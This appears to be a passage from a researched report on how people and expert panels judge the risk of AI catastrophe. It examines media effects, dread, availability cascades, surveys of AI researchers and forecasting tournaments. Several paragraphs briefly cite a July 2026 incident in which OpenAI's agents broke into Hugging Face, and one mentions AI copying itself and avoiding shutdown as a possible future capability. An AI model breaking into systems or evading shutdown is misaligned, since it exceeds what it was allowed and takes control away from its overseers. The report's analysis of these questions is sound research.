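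The original team never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic causes differently from undramatic ones. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran that test on their data and on two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that had also measured people's estimates and media coverage. He classed 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, based on the original team's remarks, and left two unclassified. To check this classification, he had 250 people rate how dramatic each cause was, and their ratings largely agreed with it.

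Pachur measured distortion by comparing ranks. When N causes are ordered from rarest to most common, the cause in place r has a relative rank of (r − 1)/(N − 1), which runs from 0 to 1. The 11th of 41 causes has a relative rank of 0.25. If it comes 31st when the causes are ordered from least to most media coverage, its media rank is 0.75, and the media distortion is the difference, +0.50. Pachur calculated the same difference for people's estimates. He then used regression models to test whether dramatic causes had larger upward distortions than undramatic ones, allowing for how common each cause was.

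The table gives the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if drama makes a difference with how probable they are if it doesn't. A factor of 8 means the data are eight times as probable if it does, and a factor of 0.2 means they are five times as probable if it doesn't.

| Data | People giving estimates | Does drama distort coverage? | Does drama distort people's estimates? |
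|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| These three combined | 204 | 2,430 | 0.14 |
| All 11 datasets with estimates | – | – | 0.40 |

The German figure for coverage is weak, but it rises to 62 when the model uses the 250 people's ratings instead of the two classes. So all three countries' media favoured dramatic deaths, while only the 1978 participants overestimated them. In the three studies combined, being dramatic moved a cause up by about 0.26 in coverage, or ten places in a list of 41, but by about 0.03, or one place, in people's estimates.

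Pachur also found that media coverage did not help predict the estimates once the model included a cause's true frequency and the number of cases that people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances. The number of personal cases was a strong predictor, with a Bayes factor of about 120. The Swiss result is especially hard to reconcile with the textbook account, because the Swiss study measured coverage by asking participants to count the deaths they could recall from news, films and novels. Dramatic deaths came to mind readily but did not inflate participants' estimates, which suggests that people discount cases they know only from the media.

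The full data are less decisive than the paper's subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds". Eight further datasets contain people's estimates but no measure of coverage. When these are included, people rank dramatic causes about two places too high in a list of 41, with a plausible range from zero to about four. The Bayes factor of 0.40 is inconclusive. When Pachur used the drama ratings instead of the two classes, the plausible range excluded zero. Drama may therefore have a small effect on judgement, although it would be far smaller than the effect on coverage.

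People can also rank risks correctly while badly misjudging their size. Someone who thinks tornadoes kill ten times as many people as they do may still put them in the right place on the list, and disputes about AI are often about the size of a risk rather than its rank. Pachur also limits his claim to judged frequency, and accepts that coverage may still affect how concerned people are, how risky a technology seems to them and what reaches the political agenda.

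His reassuring result may not apply to AI catastrophe. People asked about diabetes can disregard news coverage and think of their relatives, but no one has relatives who died in an AI takeover. Anyone who discounts the media on that risk must rely on arguments, fiction and expert opinion, most of which also arrive through the media.

In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Tversky tested how a single news story, rather than years of coverage, affects risk estimates made minutes later. Undergraduates who read a short newspaper report of a tragic death gave higher estimates of how often many kinds of harm occur. To the researchers' surprise, the increase was no larger for risks that resembled the one in the story, and a cheerful story lowered estimates across the board. Mood explains this better than availability, since reading about a fire should not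 make cases of leukaemia easier to recall. If AI news has the same effect, a report about one threat could raise estimates for all threats, even unrelated ones.

### Dread, and what death tolls leave out

People also judge how risky a hazard is by more than the number of deaths. In the late 1970s Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Lichtenstein began asking people to rate hazards for overall risk and for qualities such as newness, controllability and whether exposure is voluntary. In these "psychometric" studies, most of the qualities fall into two groups. Dread covers lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity (Slovic's "unknown risk") covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Slovic's 1987 review, *Perception of Risk*, reports that dread is more closely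 related than unfamiliarity to how risky lay people consider a hazard and how strictly they want governments to regulate it.

Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Both lay groups estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of the 30 in an average year, but they feared a disastrous year. The experts' risk ratings closely followed annual deaths.

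Advanced AI would probably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. A person who calls it "very risky" may therefore mean that it is new, uncontrollable and imposed on them by companies, without having estimated a probability.

Slovic argued that lay people's idea of risk is richer than the experts', because it includes fairness, consent and the fate of future generations, which a count of deaths omits. He did not treat the gap between the two groups as an error to correct. He also argued that an accident can matter as a signal. The public learns little from a train crash that kills many people, because trains are a familiar system, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system may show that its operators do not understand it. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, yet it led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to reactors elsewhere.

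A hypothetical example shows why this can be rational. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the operators of a new technology have poor control over it, and that a certain kind of accident is ten times as likely under poor control as under good control. After one such accident, that person should raise the estimated chance of poor control to (0.1 × 10)/(0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1), or 53%, even if nobody was hurt. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents could justify a similar revision. Its size should depend on how much more likely the break-in was under poor control than under good control, which is a technical question that can't be settled by measuring public alarm.

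In *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that lay people often disagree with experts because they have the facts wrong, not because they hold richer values. The same person can have the facts wrong and hold richer values. Unfairness or lack of consent can be a good reason to prioritize a threat, but neither makes a catastrophe more probable.

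### How alarm spreads

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues tried to explain why some minor events cause an uproar while some serious hazards attract little notice. Information about an event passes through scientists, journalists, public agencies, campaign groups and friends, whom they call "stations". Each selects details and adds an interpretation. People then respond by avoiding a product, suing a company or demanding new rules, and the effects can spread to firms and technologies unconnected to the event. Stations can weaken a signal as well as strengthen it. Indoor radon, for example, causes thousands of lung cancer deaths a year in the United States but has never caused as much alarm as Three Mile Island.

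The framework is more useful for tracing what happened than for predicting it, because almost any public reaction counts as either amplification or attenuation. It also needs a benchmark, because we can't say that society has amplified a risk without knowing how large a reaction was warranted. Death statistics provide a rough benchmark for radon, but not for extinction by AI.

The economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein described a more specific mechanism in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). In an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and they repeat it more as they find it more plausible. The process is partly informational, because people who know little about a subject treat the apparent beliefs of others as evidence, and partly reputational, because people who have doubts keep quiet or profess a belief they don't hold to avoid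 disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, journalists or companies that try to start or direct a cascade. One of their main cases is Love Canal, a chemical waste site in Niagara Falls, New York. Fear of the site helped bring about the 1980 Superfund law on toxic waste, although they considered the evidence of harm to residents' health thin.

A simple model shows how the informational part can go wrong even when everyone reasons well. Suppose a product is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and people announce in turn which they think it is. Each has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. If the first two people say "dangerous", a third whose own clue points to safety should still say "dangerous", because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so their announcements add no information. When the product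 is safe, the first two clues will both be wrong 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and a thousand people may then call it dangerous because of those two errors.

The same process can spread false reassurance if the first two people say "safe". The rapid spread of an alarm is therefore no evidence that it is mistaken, and Kuran and Sunstein's proposals for institutions that would limit cascades depend on someone checking the underlying claim. However, a cascade does make the number of people who repeat a claim weaker evidence that it is true. The many commentators who repeated Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in September 2026 were all passing on one estimate.

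### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Critics of the focus on extinction argue that talk of AI ending humanity distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in each of the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

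In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

The three experiments covered 19 outcomes in all, including willingness to sign a petition and support for regulation. The published test of the distraction hypothesis uses three:

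- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The next table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. The last column gives the chance of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

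| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
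| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven ratings for immediate risks fell, whereas the ratings should generally have fallen if extinction headlines distracted people. That fall, in perceived impact in Study 2, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so it deserves some weight, but ratings on the same scale rose slightly in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. That resembles Johnson and Tversky's result, in which one gloomy story raised estimates of unrelated risks.

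People in every group, including the control group, rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, and rated AI as less capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equal. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, leads with this gap. But the gap doesn't show whether the headlines distracted people from present harms, because they could have done so even if present harms remained the greater worry.

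The experiments are less informative than the paper's title may suggest about whether such headlines raise the perceived risk of extinction. The headlines clearly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But people could give a high rating because AI *could* cause a catastrophe, even if they thought it very unlikely to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed after Study 1 that the question might mix likelihood with impact, so they later asked about the two separately, but they report effects on those separate questions only for immediate risks. They also asked for ratings, not percentages, so the increase can't be converted into a change in p(doom).

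Rating scales are also a limited test of distraction, because a participant can give every risk a 9, while a regulator with 20 inspectors or a newspaper with one front page has to choose between risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open distraction's effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

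### Whether warnings raise estimates of catastrophe

A few smaller studies asked people about the danger itself before and after a warning. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then answered again. In the main poll, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3%.

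Even that small increase is hard to attribute to the arguments. One of the eleven was a dummy, presented as showing a threat to humanity although its only content was that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People rated it the third most compelling. Giving people counterarguments mattered more than the choice of argument. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. In later rounds without counterarguments, estimates rose overall. AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so something else may have differed between the rounds, but the reversal suggests that a warning's effect depends heavily on whether counterarguments accompany it.

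The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. A reader commenting on the post offered a plausible reason. According to the argument, experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction, but the median participant's initial estimate was 11%. Participants who started above the experts' figure therefore had a reason to lower their estimates.

AI specialists seem hard to move in either direction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and randomly assigned each to read one of four passages. The four included a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, a sober argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Before and after the reading, Field measured their agreement with nine statements,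 such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Concern rose slightly, but no effect was statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the study could have detected only a large effect.

Reading several alarming articles in one sitting changed some of people's views about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, an experiment mainly about whether human-like descriptions of AI affect opinion, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society much less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed their fear of losing control over AI, the view closest to the articles' subject.

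Part of the drop on safety testing could come from the questions themselves, because the researchers asked different ones before and after to avoid repetition, always in the same order. The item on AI's effect on society did not have this problem. In the main experiment, Hou and colleagues found that replacing phrases such as "how they think" with neutral wording made little or no difference to readers' views. A text's claims about the danger may matter more than how vividly it describes the machine.

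Asking people whether a text changed their minds suggests much larger effects than comparing their answers before and after they read it. In a pilot that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% said they had become more concerned. In the main AI Impacts poll, which compared each person's two answers, 20% raised their probability estimate. The studies used different materials and measured different things, but people who have just read a warning can also easily guess which answer its author hopes for.

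### The Harvard event survey

The largest reported shift in probability comes from people who chose to attend a talk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. After a 13-minute talk, he spoke for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of identical surveys given before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

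Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median from 50% to 70%. The median rose more because attendees chose from seven bands, which the researchers converted to midpoints, so it could only jump from the midpoint of the 40–60% band to that of the 60–80% band. Of the 89 attendees, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean is the better guide to the size of the shift, and comparing the mean before with the median after would make the shift look about three times as large.

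Newcomers to the subject moved most:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense if experts had already heard the arguments, though the fall among experts comes from just two people. The survey also measured familiarity only after the event, so people who changed their minds may have underestimated how much they knew beforehand.

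These figures cannot show how the same event would affect the general public. People who choose to attend a talk arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone are unusual, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Half of those who attended are missing from the analysis, and they may have reacted differently. Because there was no control group, the survey also cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the wish to agree with a speaker after listening to him for an hour. It would have helped to compare the audience with similar people who answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject. Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the survey, which is another reason to want a replication by someone else.

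### News of real incidents

No randomised experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether news of a real AI incident changes people's estimates of catastrophic risk. The nearest substitute is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious, a message-testing firm, played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. In the first round, in July 2026, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

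For the second round, in August, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants stopped dismissing talk of future catastrophes as scaremongering.

The comparison is suggestive but badly confounded, because the firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The firm gives no figures for the size of the change. Its scripts were also designed to build support for safety rules, so they may have a much larger effect than an ordinary news report. In national polling, the share of Americans who said AI was having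 a negative effect on society rose only from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

In a proper test, researchers would randomly assign people to read about a real incident, an expert's warning or an unrelated story, then ask them for separate probabilities for misuse and loss of control. The answers would show whether people change their estimate only for the threat in the incident or become more pessimistic about risks in general, as Johnson and Tversky's students did. Asking again a month later would show whether the change lasts.

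Two randomised experiments on other topics show why researchers also need to measure policy views separately. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about cuts to science funding delaying their appointment with a medical specialist. In the other, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily routine. Some participants instead read an expert-written story on the same topic, and others wrote about something unrelated.

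In both experiments, writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. That is enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 64th percentile. Support for policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding, where the increase over the group that wrote about something unrelated was not statistically significant. The experiments measured policy support differently, which may explain some of the gap. In both, people who knew little about the subject tended to change most, as at Harvard.

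*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction had failed to produce lasting public mobilisation, partly because they don't relate to people's own lives. But people may support rules against catastrophe even if it doesn't seem plausible or close to them. In the first round of the Engagious tests, when the case for catastrophic risk was not persuading conservatives, participants backed all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

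## Estimates from panels of AI experts and forecasters

The best-known evidence of expert opinion on catastrophic AI risk comes from a large survey of AI researchers, a tournament that compared experts with experienced forecasters, and a panel that rated threats one at a time. Their headline estimates range from a fraction of 1% to more than 20%. Much of that spread comes from asking about different outcomes and deadlines, and in different question formats. The rest is real disagreement, which months of organised debate hardly reduced.

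### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published the previous year in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the final results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Nearly every respondent answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. All three described the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they named different causes and only one set a deadline. The means in the table come from the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

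| Cause named in the question | Deadline | People | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median estimate was 5% for extinction from AI advances in general and 10% for extinction through loss of control, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be the more probable of the two. The 2022 survey, in which about 150 people answered each question, produced the same medians.

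The doubling is mostly due to people's tendency to give round numbers. Few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so the median reaches 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. For loss of control, 51% of respondents did, compared with 47% for AI advances. Different people answered each question, so this four-point difference could be due to chance in the random assignment.

The mean for loss of control was 3.2 points higher. Given the spread of answers, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys. The 2022 means differed in the same direction (20.5% against 15.7%). The wording therefore probably raised estimates, but by about a fifth on average, far less than the medians suggest. Support theory would predict an increase, because the narrower question names a mechanism that people can picture. Some respondents may also have assumed that humans could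 not control AI, and estimated how likely extinction would be in that case. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

The format of the question made more difference than the named cause. Respondents also had to assume that AI will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome again had a median of 5%, but its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the direct question. The mean should have been at least as high, because "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction or disempowerment, and assuming such capable AI should, if anything, raise the estimate. Showing respondents the alternatives seems to have lowered their estimates, much as asking medical students about survival or death removed the excess in their answers.

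The survey is also one of the few records of expert opinion before and after a burst of AI news. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI. This news apparently led researchers to expect powerful AI sooner but not to consider it more dangerous. The year by which they gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their mean estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and their answers to the two extinction questions hardly changed. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but researchers from the original two answered much like the rest.

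### Objections to the survey

Only 15% of those contacted took part, and critics suspect that worried researchers were the most likely to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents received $50, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She accepts that AI safety researchers probably take part more often, but only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

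That is good evidence against the idea that a few activists produced the 5%. It is weaker evidence that self-selection made no difference, because answers cluster at round numbers and the median can stay the same even when opinion shifts. If the share answering 10% or more fell from 47% to 35%, the median would remain 5% as long as most people still answered at least 5%. Some known imbalances would also tend to lower the estimate. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher medians for extinction. Grace suggests paying some invitees much more than $50 to see whether the additional respondents answer differently, which would be a better test than any argument from the existing data.

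The forecasts' sensitivity to wording is a harder criticism to answer. When the researchers asked how many years it would take for AI to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, the answer was 17 years. When they asked how likely this was within a given number of years, the responses implied 34 years. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116. Grace and colleagues treat these gaps as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy, and they use several wordings so that readers can see the problem.

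A related objection is that people who write "5%" may mean something far smaller, since members of the public have given drastically lower figures after seeing examples of rare events. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would more likely enter 0% or 1%, and that respondents who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Both points are reasonable, but a better test would be to show the same examples to half of a sample of AI researchers.

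She concedes more about the outcome, since the questions combine extinction with similarly severe disempowerment, and some respondents mentioned harms other than extinction in their written comments. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, in most cases without a deadline, so "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" is a misquotation.

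AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon", but does not appear to have published them. So the main evidence on what AI researchers as a profession believe is three years old.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Accounts differ on whether there were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts or the reverse. Grace and colleagues report that 88 superforecasters forecast the risk of extinction from AI, which is possible only if there were 89 superforecasters.

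The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median 2100 forecasts for all causes, and Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives those for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% (AI experts) |
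| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% (all experts) |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Their AI estimates differed by a factor of about six for catastrophe and eight for extinction, so they disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen, and less about whether it would kill everyone. The AI experts' 3% is a rough estimate. Grace and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.49% to 10% for it, and the superforecasters' interval is 0.10% to 0.75%.

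Neither group is representative of its profession. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as one of its top priorities, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

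Although some estimates of the risk from AI were low, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among different threats to humanity.

### Why the two sides did not converge

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants debated in teams, with bonuses for persuasive arguments, but after four months neither side had changed the other's views much. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because decades would pass before any result could embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long run and overestimated how worried others were.

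The contrast between long-run and short-run forecasts is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it far surpasses people would also make ordinary predictions for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. Several participants blamed the format instead. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of mostly anonymous usernames, and another wished for calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

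Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe from every source. This could be because careful thinkers see less danger, or because typical estimates in the tournament were low and people with typical views find it easier to guess the views of others.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group that discussed only AI risk. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven "concerned" experts for eight weeks. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned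 experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, although many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussion. The institute had picked people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not measure how divided experts are in general. The gap persisted even though each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which makes simple misunderstanding an unlikely cause.

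The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even so, the answer would be expected to close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. Near-term economic effects, which are often argued about in public, were weak cruxes.

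The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The concerned group then put the probability of a bad outcome from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Because both the deadline and the severity threshold changed, this comparison cannot separate their effects. Timing clearly matters, however. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, but the concerned group's median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics considered their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high, so the 0.12% figure should not be read as a dismissal of the danger.

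### What the tournament got wrong about AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
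| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four results came from the same surge in the ability of language models, so the evidence is much weaker than that, perhaps not much stronger than a single result would be.

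Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The correlations between accuracy on these questions and views of long-run risk were all close to zero. The experts' record therefore doesn't show that they were also right about extinction.

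Faster progress should still affect an estimate that depended on slow progress. When a follow-up question asked the superforecasters to assume that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, but only to about 1%. This suggests that most of their disagreement with the experts would remain even if they fully agreed with them on timing.

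### Rating 24 threats one by one

The panel run by Saeri and colleagues was designed to show which AI threats deserve the most attention, which the survey and the tournament do little to show. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

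For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). "Substantial" harm meant up to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" harm meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or intangible harms such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

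Any single scale for such different harms is inevitably imprecise. The researchers note that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that a $50 billion loss falls between two levels. They had raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that each year. The experts were judging harm over five years, so a steady loss of just over $20 billion a year could apparently count as a catastrophe without any single disaster.

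The experts made their estimates under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
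|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (17–26%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12–22%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15–28%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12–25%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (9–18%) | 5–10% |

The order within this list means little, because the average severities differ by at most 0.05 and the intervals overlap. Which risks make the top five also depends on the measure. Misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, had about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. That is higher than the chance for false information, but misalignment is not on the list because the ranking uses average harm, which includes smaller harms. A government concerned mainly with disasters would do better to rank risks by their chance of catastrophe.

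Each estimate depends on its scenario, which news reports can easily omit. The 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities assumes that nobody adds safeguards. Someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, and otherwise shares the panel's views, would put the overall chance of such a catastrophe at about 17%.

The difference between the scenarios seems to show where action would help most. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, meaning a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, fell by more than half. The estimate for power centralisation fell by less, and those for environmental harm and for unemployment with inequality also stayed above 10%. But the researchers point out that risks with higher estimates had more room to fall. The scenario also named no specific measures, so experts may have imagined different ones, such as mandatory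 testing or voluntary pledges, and the comparison can't show what any particular policy would achieve.

### Why "18 of 24" is not an overall risk

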